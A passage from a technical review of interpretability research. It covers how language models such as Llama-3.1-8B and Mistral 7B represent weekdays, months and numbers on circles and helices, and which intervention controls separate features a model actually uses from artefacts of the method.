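Finding circles in a network doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Zhong and colleagues, who named the method above the "clock", also found networks that use another they called the "pizza", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. Researchers can also easily look for the wrong circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies until the researchers switched to a transform suited to multiplication and found a few clean ones. Someone who looks only for a period of seven in a weekday calculation could miss its structure in the same way.

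Engels and colleagues suspected that large models use a clock or pizza algorithm for weekdays. They saw no circle of answers in the top principal components at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral 7B. They then used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. However, they did not intervene on this circle, and a model could work out the answer by other means and only then represent it on a circle.

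### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly. They modelled the activation at the token for a number $a$ as $\mathbf{h}_a = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{b}(a)$, where $\mathbf{C}$ is a fitted matrix and

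$$\mathbf{b}(a) = \Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big).$$

With one period $T$, the numbers wind around a circle while moving along a line, which makes a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27 shares its period-10 position with 7 and 17, and its period-2 position with all odd numbers. The linear part and the period of 100 distinguish numbers with different tens digits.

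To test the fit, they took a prompt with one number changed, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix value for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts for each task:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
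| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than principal components for addition and subtraction but worse on the other three tasks, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. Overfitting is unlikely to explain its success in addition, because it also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix dimensions from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so there is evidence that these dimensions are necessary for addition as well as sufficient.

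Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, a fitted nine-parameter helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last-token activation better than 27 principal components did. GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Over 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten, an error that leaves the positions for periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

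They call this the clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so they have not shown that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. The sum's helix also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models. They suggest Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of values, may let it use additional algorithms.

### Where Llama combines the day and the offset

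Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses periods similar to the helix's for calendar questions, even though none of the helix's periods is seven or twelve. They asked the model about weekdays ("What day is three days after Friday?"), months, and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets up to twice the length of the cycle. They compared these tasks with ordinary addition of numbers from 1 to 100.

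They began by patching whole activations in the weekday task. The offset reaches the last token at around layer 15. Patching the day at its own token stops working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention then copies the day to the last token as well. From layer 18, the last token determines the answer. Feucht and colleagues next trained DAS subspaces at that token, just before and just after the layer 18 MLP:

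| Task | Model's accuracy, all offsets | Accuracy, offsets up to one cycle | IIA for input before MLP | IIA for offset before MLP | IIA for answer after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 71% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Months | 65% | 82% | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Hours | 71% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 97% | – | 62% | 64% | 97% |

After the MLP, DAS could no longer change the calendar inputs separately. The IIA for the input month, for instance, fell by about 80 points. This makes it unlikely that the answer subspace just holds both inputs side by side, as the entailment subspace in BERT did. The inputs' lower scores in ordinary addition may mean that the model begins to combine them before this layer.

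If the layer 18 MLP worked by rotating the weekday circle, a circle of answers should appear right after the MLP. A circular probe found the input day's circle at the day token across layers, but it couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. However, the probe searches only the top five principal components, so it could have missed a circle at layer 18 of Llama. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the answer circle only after subtracting the effects of the two inputs.

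Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. With January as 1, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every month question in which the month and offset added up to at most 12, but only 55 per cent of the rest. Rotation shouldn't produce this difference, since the step from December to January is like any other. But the harder group also contains every question with an offset longer than a full cycle. For offsets of up to seven days, their figures work out at 20 of 21 correct within the week and 25 of 28 past Sunday, hardly a difference. For offsets of up to twelve months, the gap is larger: 66 of 66 correct up to December and 52 of 78 beyond it. Yet Llama 3 8B got 77 of the same 78 questions right when they were worded as Engels and colleagues had worded them and only months counted as possible answers. The errors are therefore at most weak evidence about the mechanism.

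### Swapping sums between calendars and arithmetic

Patches between different tasks are much better evidence. If the model computes "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 before converting 14 into February, its activation between those two steps should be interchangeable with one from "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this at the last token by joining the two tasks' answer subspaces and patching the combined subspace, which has 8 + 16 = 24 dimensions for months and addition.

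Patching "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The later layers converted the sum into a month, so the patch did more than copy over the number token.

This result alone could come from a dormant pathway, where later layers can convert numbers into months but never do so in normal runs. Patching in the other direction addresses much of this concern, because it shows what the subspace contains when the model answers a normal month question. When the researchers patched "six months after August" into an addition, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60 per cent of month patches gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and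 no patch made the model answer with a month.

At layer 18, the activation still distinguishes sums that a twelve-month circle would merge. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but patching their activations into an addition problem always produced different outputs. Even among month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63 per cent of the patches gave the correct sum, which here is 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month, which for 30 is June.

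The extra 100 remains unexplained. Patching "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and patches from weekday and hour questions had the same side effect. Feucht and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums in those questions are always small. This would fit the fact that 14 and 114 have the same position in the cycle for every period from 2 to 100 that they use.

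Weekdays, the central example in this debate, gave the messiest results. When the researchers patched a weekday question into an addition, the model's answer was four higher than expected, such as 10 instead of 6. They therefore counted Monday as 5 when patching in the other direction. They chose this numbering after seeing the results, which makes the success rate for weekdays less impressive than the one for months. They admit they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

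### Steering by phase

Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the sum in the periodic format of the number helix. They trained linear probes on the last token of ordinary addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for each period $T$. They then used the same probes to steer the model towards a chosen sum $n'$ on calendar questions.

Let $\hat{s}_T$ and $\hat{c}_T$ be the probe outputs for a period and $r_T=\sqrt{\hat{s}_T^2+\hat{c}_T^2}$ their distance from the origin. The target angle, or phase, is $\theta_T = 2\pi n'/T$. Steering adds

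$$\sum_T\Big[(\alpha r_T\sin\theta_T-\hat{s}_T)\,\mathbf{u}_{\sin}^{(T)}+(\alpha r_T\cos\theta_T-\hat{c}_T)\,\mathbf{u}_{\cos}^{(T)}\Big]$$

to the activation, where each $\mathbf{u}$ is a probe's weight vector divided by its squared length. This gives the probe outputs the target phase and multiplies their distance from the origin by $\alpha$. For example, "four months after March" has a sum of 7. To steer it to 6, one sets the phases to 0 degrees for period 2, 72 degrees for period 5 and 216 degrees for period 10, and expects "June" in place of "July". For months and hours, the researchers also set the phases for periods 20 and 50.

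Averaged over prompts, steering moved the probability to the intended answer on all the calendar tasks. The probes weren't trained on these tasks, and their loss rewarded reading sums accurately, so this success doesn't come from optimizing the probes for a large effect on the output.

However, steering needed $\alpha = 10$, which moves the activation to ten times its original distance from the origin in each plane. Even then, steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". One possible reason is that the rest of the activation still contained the old sum. The result shows that later layers respond to the phases as the base-10 account predicts, but not that the phases are enough to determine the answer without this scaling.

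For weekdays, the steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10 and worked best with Saturday as 0. This is still compatible with Monday as 5, because counting on from Monday makes the next Saturday 10, and 10 and 0 have the same phase at all three periods.

They also can't be all the model uses for weekdays, because together they identify only the last digit of a sum. With Monday as 1, a sum of 2 means Tuesday but a sum of 12 means Friday. Sums of 3 and 13 conflict in the same way, as do 4 and 14. Llama-3.1-8B got 20 of 21 questions right with sums up to 7 and 43 of 49 with sums from 8 to 14, which it couldn't have done from the last digit alone. Later layers must get the missing information from longer periods or from some other trace of the day and the offset.

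### Twenty-eight shared neurons

To test what the model depends on in normal runs, Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that write the sum. In the layer 18 MLP, they selected those whose output vectors overlapped most with the answer subspace for addition. They chose the cut-off by eye, which left 28 neurons, or about 0.2 per cent of the layer. When they selected neurons separately for each calendar task, they found 15 for weekdays, 16 for months and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

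They then set the 28 neurons to zero, or set every other neuron in that layer to zero:

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

This is good evidence that the model normally relies on these neurons in all four tasks. The effect also held for other wordings of the weekday question. With one wording, removing the neurons lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent. But the model still performs well above chance without them, so other components must contribute to the answer.

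The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum increases. Each group's outputs lie mainly in the plane that the probes found for the same period, and they add up to a vector that points roughly to the sum's position on that period's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and the period-5 and period-10 vectors both point to 2 on their circles. The model does something like modular addition here, but on circles suited to decimal numbers. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

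We can also see part of how the neurons combine the inputs. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two numbers from the activation, applies a non-linear function to one, and multiplies them. In one period-5 neuron, the first number is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, and the sum of the hour and the offset then also leaves a remainder of 1. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the two numbers in this way. The trigonometric identities also need products of the two inputs, but Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement those identities.

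### Carrying an input and doing the addition

The base-10 results are compatible with the circle interventions because the two groups studied different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word that names the day, which worked in early layers and faded around layers 15 to 17. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token around layer 18, after attention has copied the day there. If the circle at "Tuesday" indicates which day the prompt names, moving it to Thursday will change the answer regardless of how the model adds the offset. The model can therefore need the circle to identify the day without rotating it to do the addition.

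The wedge-shaped maps from Mistral don't show that the model adds by rotation either, since the same wedges would appear if it converted the selected day into a number before adding. The circle of answers in late layers also fits a model that converts its sum back into a day. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how that conversion works, so the late circle may still be involved in it.

The evidence for this combined account comes from different models and prompts. Engels and colleagues had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B complete statements, while Feucht and colleagues used questions, studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and caution against assuming the mechanism exists in other models. At the input word, Feucht and colleagues patched whole activations and used a probe to read the circle, but they did not causally test the circle itself. We can therefore only infer that the input circle matters in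 Llama-3.1-8B from the fact that it does in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Neither study shows whether Mistral uses base-10 addition for weekdays.

An experiment could connect the two sets of results by rotating the day at the input word in Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the phases of the sum at layer 18. Moving Tuesday to Thursday should advance the period-10 phase by 72 degrees, since the sum rises by two. Moving Saturday to Monday is the same rotation on the weekday circle, but if the model counts Monday as 1 and Saturday as 6, the sum falls by five and the period-10 phase should change by 180 degrees.

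## Do positions between the weekdays mean anything to the model?

Most of the circle interventions put the activation at one of seven points. A circle also contains the angles in between, and a point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday might represent something intermediate, such as midnight or uncertainty between the two days. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on the fitted shape corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. Anyone who steers a model gradually along a curve and treats each step as meaningful relies on this assumption. But researchers observe only seven clusters of activations, and the arcs between them come from the curve they fit. To support the assumption, they would have to show that real prompts produce activations on the arcs and that later layers treat those activations as intermediate values.

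### Two results that suggested a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B each day of the week preceded by "very early on" or "very late on". They projected the layer 30 activations into the plane of the plain weekday activations. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next, as expected if the angle encoded time. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. But the evidence is a plot, with no intervention or control phrases, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the shift or whether any extra words would have caused one.

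The second result comes from the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which probability moved through neighbouring days in order. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and worked with activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, in addition to the curve through the average activation for each answer. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged these lists for each answer and fitted the curve to the square roots of the averages, because the ordinary distance between square roots is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

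They then steered from each day to every other day in 50 steps, averaging the results over 16 prompts. At each step, they compared the model's output $p$ with the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, using

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i},$$

which is zero if the two match. Summed over the path, this came to 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for steering in a straight line. They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the fitted activation curve fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

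There are two problems with reading this as evidence of intermediate meanings. First, the output curve also passes through only seven measured averages, so a low score means the steered outputs lie close to another interpolated curve. Nobody has checked that any prompt about something between two days produces such outputs. Second, the two kinds of steering differ in more than their paths, since steering along the curve changes only the top 64 principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaces all of it.

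Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99. This figure compares the fitted curves and doesn't involve running the model on any in-between activation.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The experiment used a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer, but a smooth change so close to the output may only reflect how the model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose Tuesday's logit is 5 above Wednesday's at the start of a path and 5 below it at the end, and the difference changes at a constant rate. If these are the only candidates, the probability of Tuesday is 99 per cent at the start, 92 per cent a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent halfway, 8 per cent at three quarters and 1 per cent at the end. The same smooth transition would occur between "cat" and "dog", where the midpoint needn't mean anything.

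### Steering early in the network

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, where most of the computation is still to come. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", with each of the seven days. For every day $d$, they averaged the activations at the weekday token to get a centroid $\mathbf{c}_d$. They then fitted a closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the seven centroids in calendar order, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. For an activation $\mathbf{a}$ from a prompt that names day $s$, the steered activation is

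$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a} + \sigma(u) - \mathbf{c}_s.$$

If $u$ is the position of another day, this adds the difference between the two days' averages. Other values of $u$ put the activation on an arc. The rest of the sentence's influence on $\mathbf{a}$ does not change.

The main experiment did not use arithmetic questions because they make the model name a day, which might produce discrete behaviour even if the representation were continuous. The seven weekday names had 73.9 per cent of the probability at the answer position of the arithmetic prompts, compared with 2.1 per cent at the end of the new sentences.

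Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the curve at constant speed, but the output changed in steps. It barely changed near each weekday, then changed quickly on the arc to the next. The radius-angle maps from Mistral could not have shown this pattern. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The steps also became more pronounced from layer to layer, so they don't arise only when the model converts its final activation into probabilities.

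The arithmetic questions showed the same contrast. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, while steering the answer position at layer 28 reproduced the smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The conditions differ in both token position and depth, which are hard to separate because the last token takes over from the weekday token in the middle layers. The early test therefore moves the starting day, while the late test moves the answer.

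### How strongly later layers react

The steps resemble a more general effect. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, describe how later activations can stay almost the same for most of a gradual move from one input's activation to another's, then change suddenly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that similar prompts cluster in regions where small changes to the activation have little effect, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. If real activations usually lie in such regions, low sensitivity could help identify the positions on the weekday circle that the model normally uses.

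Sensitivity here means how much a small change to an earlier activation changes a later one. If moving the layer 2 activation by 0.01 moves the layer 28 activation by 0.03, the sensitivity in that direction is 3. The Jacobian matrix contains these responses for all directions, and its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines them into one number. Gupta and colleagues measured this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the circle's centre, out to 1.6 times the radius.

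The map had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended outwards as spokes. The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the push. These are the ratios of the sensitivity between the days to the sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
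| Random direction unrelated to the weekdays | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios in the first row are another measure of the steps. Any network that sorts activations into seven days and ignores small errors would produce them. The other rows are better evidence that activations on the arcs are unusual, because a push in an unrelated direction has nothing to do with switching days. But the difference in those rows is only 9 per cent in Llama, and there is none in GPT-2 XL.

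### Does the angle encode the time of day?

If the model represented time continuously, with Tuesday's position corresponding to noon, 11 pm on Tuesday would lie almost halfway to Wednesday, a shift of about 24 degrees if the days were evenly spaced. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in Mistral, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

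The activation at the weekday token did contain the time, but mostly outside the weekday plane. The plane held only 0.2 per cent of the variation among the average activations for different hours. The first principal component mainly tracked the hour, and the second and third mainly tracked the day.

A small shift could still matter if later layers were sensitive to it, so the researchers also intervened. They used sentences that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm" and "19:00", and treated the hours as a circle when averaging, so that 11 pm and 1 am average to midnight.

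They then moved the activation at the weekday token up to halfway towards the next or previous day. If the angle encoded time, this should have changed the predicted hour by up to twelve hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A push of the same length in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The researchers also took the average difference between late and early prompts, removed the part that pointed along the circle, and pushed by the same length in the remaining direction. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

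The last result rules out the possibility that the model had already taken the time of day from another token, in which case no change at the weekday token could have had an effect. It is strong evidence that Llama does not get the time of day from the angle, at least in these sentences. Mistral might differ, since Engels and colleagues never measured how the shifts in Mistral affect its output.

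### Uncertainty between two days

Positions between the days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the balance between the two days in five steps, from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second to the reverse. They combined these five wordings with all 21 pairs of days, in both orders, and 32 endings, which gave 6,720 prompts. They read the layer 28 activation at the full stop, after both days had appeared.

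As the two days became more evenly balanced, the activations moved towards the centre. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent shorter than when the sentence fully favoured one day. Their angles stayed close to that of one of the two candidate days. For days two apart, the distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the typical offset from the nearest day's angle changed only from 0.22 to 0.19 days. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were close to that day's angle instead.

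Averaging can hide this pattern. Suppose half of the activations lie at Monday, (1, 0), and half at Wednesday, (−0.22, 0.97). Their mean, (0.39, 0.49), points exactly in Tuesday's direction, although no activation lies near that mean. The researchers therefore analysed the two clusters separately.

"Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" arguably describes a flight that leaves on both days, with no uncertainty. But the results were similar with five other sets of phrases, including percentages and "Perhaps X, perhaps Y". The two clusters were too close to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, the pairs for which an intermediate position would make the most sense. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that distance from the centre represents how strongly a day is present, but the researchers didn't test whether moving an activation inwards makes the model less certain.

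### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs might represent something other than time or uncertainty, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly. They took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They fitted a weekday plane to a third of the excerpts and projected the rest into it, again using layer 28 but this time at the weekday token itself.

Activations could appear to fill the arcs between days without any of them moving around the circle. They looked this way at first, because those for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius and neighbouring days were 0.90 of a radius apart. Suppose, for example, that an excerpt's earlier words shift all seven days to the right by half a radius. Tuesday moves from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.12, 0.78). Measured from the original centre, it now appears about a third of the way back to Monday, although Monday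 has moved by the same amount.

To distinguish a shift common to all seven days from movement around the circle, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the excerpt's seven activations from each one. This removes a common shift but not a rotation, because rotating the seven days around their centre doesn't change their average. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Changing the excerpt therefore mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it.

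This makes it unlikely that the model uses the arcs at the weekday token in common contexts. But short excerpts may rarely involve anything between two days, so the search could have missed a rare use. The search also doesn't cover later tokens, where the same circle is roughly a tenth of the size.

### Are there seven separate states?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. The time-of-day and natural-text experiments are the best evidence for this. The steps and the sensitivity map fit the conclusion but could have other explanations.

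One possible explanation is that the model's vocabulary contains seven weekday names and no words for points between them. Steering around the circle changes the logits of those names a great deal, even when their probabilities are tiny. The researchers removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, each name with and without a leading space. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same peaks, so the weekday names explain part of the effect's size but not why the peaks exist.

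It is also uncertain whether low sensitivity identifies normal activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some evidence that it does, because artificial activations made by combining sparse-autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. But some of these artificial activations resembled real ones in a related test of sensitivity, so the two measures can disagree. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model's robustness depends on the direction of the push and that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement. The 26 layers between steering and readout may therefore partly explain the steps at layer 2.

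A different curve through the same seven averages might also pass through less sensitive regions. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues to test the existing interpretation, and they acknowledge that their result may be specific to that kind of curve.

Weekdays are also an easy case for the discrete view, because there are only seven of them. The finding means we can't assume that moving an activation halfway from one day to another produces a meaningful state. It doesn't undermine the interventions that move an activation all the way to another day, and it doesn't show that the circular arrangement is an artefact.

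### A quantity with values in between

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that can take intermediate values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers could then vary the distribution's mean or standard deviation (its spread) and see how the activations changed.

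With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve. One can test what lies between 300 and 400 directly, because a list with a mean of 350 is easy to make. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to identify nine means, spaced 50 apart, and found that the probe's direction for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. For weekdays, there is no obvious prompt that would allow such a check.

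They also compared two ways of steering the final-layer activations from a mean of 300 to one of 500. The straight-line method added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This moved the predicted mean to 500 but spread the predictions out far too much. Following a curve through the average activations for the means in between kept the spread closer to 100. In this case, the intermediate points correspond to distributions that the model also produces without steering.

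But the activations don't necessarily stay on the curve when the model's estimate changes. When the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations left the curve of constant spread and returned to it near 700. So even when every position on a curve has a meaning, uncertainty between two positions can move the activation off the curve, much as it moved the weekday activations towards the centre.

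The steering result has the same weakness as the late-layer weekday experiment, since almost no computation happens between the final layer and the output. Real lists with intermediate means produce intermediate activations, which is better evidence for continuity. Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, and Gupta and colleagues leave tests of other continuous concepts, such as colour, to future work.

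## Which controls separate a used feature from an artefact?

A successful patch can mislead in several ways, and each control rules out only some of them. Splitting a direction into its disconnected and output-relevant parts can expose a dormant pathway in an MLP. Patching the whole state measures the size of the site's effect without any training, and patching between tasks can show what a subspace represents when the model answers an ordinary question. But a patch that passes all these tests may still succeed only because the change is large. It may also alter more than the weekday, or act in a plane that represents something else.

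### Random planes

Any large enough change to an activation can change a model's answer, so the effect of patching a weekday plane may not be specific to that plane. The usual control patches a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but this control is too weak in a large residual stream. On average, a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains only 2/4,096 of the squared length of the difference between two activations. Patching it moves the base activation by about 2 per cent of its distance from the source, so we should expect the answer to stay the same.

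A fairer control moves the activation equally far. Let the columns of $\mathbf{P}$ span the weekday plane, let the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ span a random plane, and let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the source activation minus the base activation. The ordinary patch adds $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, and the control adds

$$\mathbf{U}\mathbf{P}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta},$$

which has the same length. Repeating this with many random planes shows how often a change of that size produces the predicted day by chance.

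Weekday prompts hardly differ along most directions in the residual stream, so a stricter version draws $\mathbf{U}$ from the leading principal components. Another version keeps those components but scrambles the order of the days. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so one can fit a circular probe to each of a few dozen wrong orders and repeat the intervention with each probe. If these probes steer the model as well as the one fitted to the calendar order, the calendar order isn't what makes the intervention work.

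*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison using noise, so it tests what disturbs the model rather than what redirects it. The paper estimated a 73-dimensional subspace for factual relations, then added noise scaled to the same length inside the subspace, outside it, or in the full space. The model tolerated a lot of noise outside the subspace but deteriorated quickly with noise inside it, a difference that the size of the change can't explain. However, the outside noise was spread over some 4,000 dimensions, so the test could have missed another small subspace to which the model is just as sensitive.

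*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how models keep track of different points of view, reports the success of its DAS subspace only as the margin above a random subspace and a second baseline. This is good practice, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, which would also beat the baselines because DAS selects subspaces for their effect on the answer.

### Untrained networks

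When researchers choose a subspace by training on the model's output, the search may create the behaviour it was meant to find. They can check for this by running the whole search on a network with random weights. In Wu and colleagues' work on Alpaca, the search on a random network scored almost as well as the midpoint variable did in the trained model. Without this baseline, the midpoint variable might have looked like a partial success.

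A plane fitted to the activations also needs this control, here because a circular probe can fit well even in an untrained network. Each weekday is its own token, so an untrained network gives each one its own random vector. Seven such vectors span six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, and a linear map can send them to any seven points, including a circle in calendar order. A circular probe on six components would therefore fit perfectly. With five components, as in the experiments of Engels and colleagues, it would still explain five sixths of the circle's variation on average, if nothing but the day varied. Fitting the same probe in an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the fit comes from training.

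A wholly random network has no trained later layers for a patch to act through, so a search that fails in one can still find a dormant pathway in the trained model. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising only the MLP they were testing. This control isn't possible for a plane in the residual stream, because no single set of weights produces the stream.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

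The freedom of a search also depends on the kind of map it uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study what happens if any invertible function can take the place of the rotation in DAS. They prove that some such function aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm, provided that:

- there are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text;
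- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the function assign each input whatever coordinates the algorithm requires, because each input has its own activation. The third lets the inverse function turn any mixture of coordinates into an activation that produces the predicted answer. Such a function could appear to find a weekday variable in a network that looks up all 49 answers in a table.

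The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, and constructing it would require perfect knowledge of the network's activations. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained flexible maps and scored them on held-out data. In a three-layer network for the hierarchical equality task, the IIA of linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, while non-linear maps scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent on an untrained version of the network. However, IIA for the identity of the first object stayed near 50 per cent even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

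They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, where they looked for the variable that records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

A successful patch is informative partly because it is restricted to a flat subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* relies on this restriction for that reason, but it also adds a random-subspace control, which it needs because the dormant pathways in GPT-2 were also linear. Smooth curves through the day averages are more flexible than planes, so they need the untrained baseline even more. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be, so researchers have to justify their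 choice with other evidence about how the model encodes information.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

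Méloux and colleagues compared two candidate algorithms by swapping groups of neurons. Each algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent at several places in the network. They also found many sub-networks that could compute XOR on their own, and the neurons in any one of them allowed several consistent interpretations. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the only variable or the only place that holds it.

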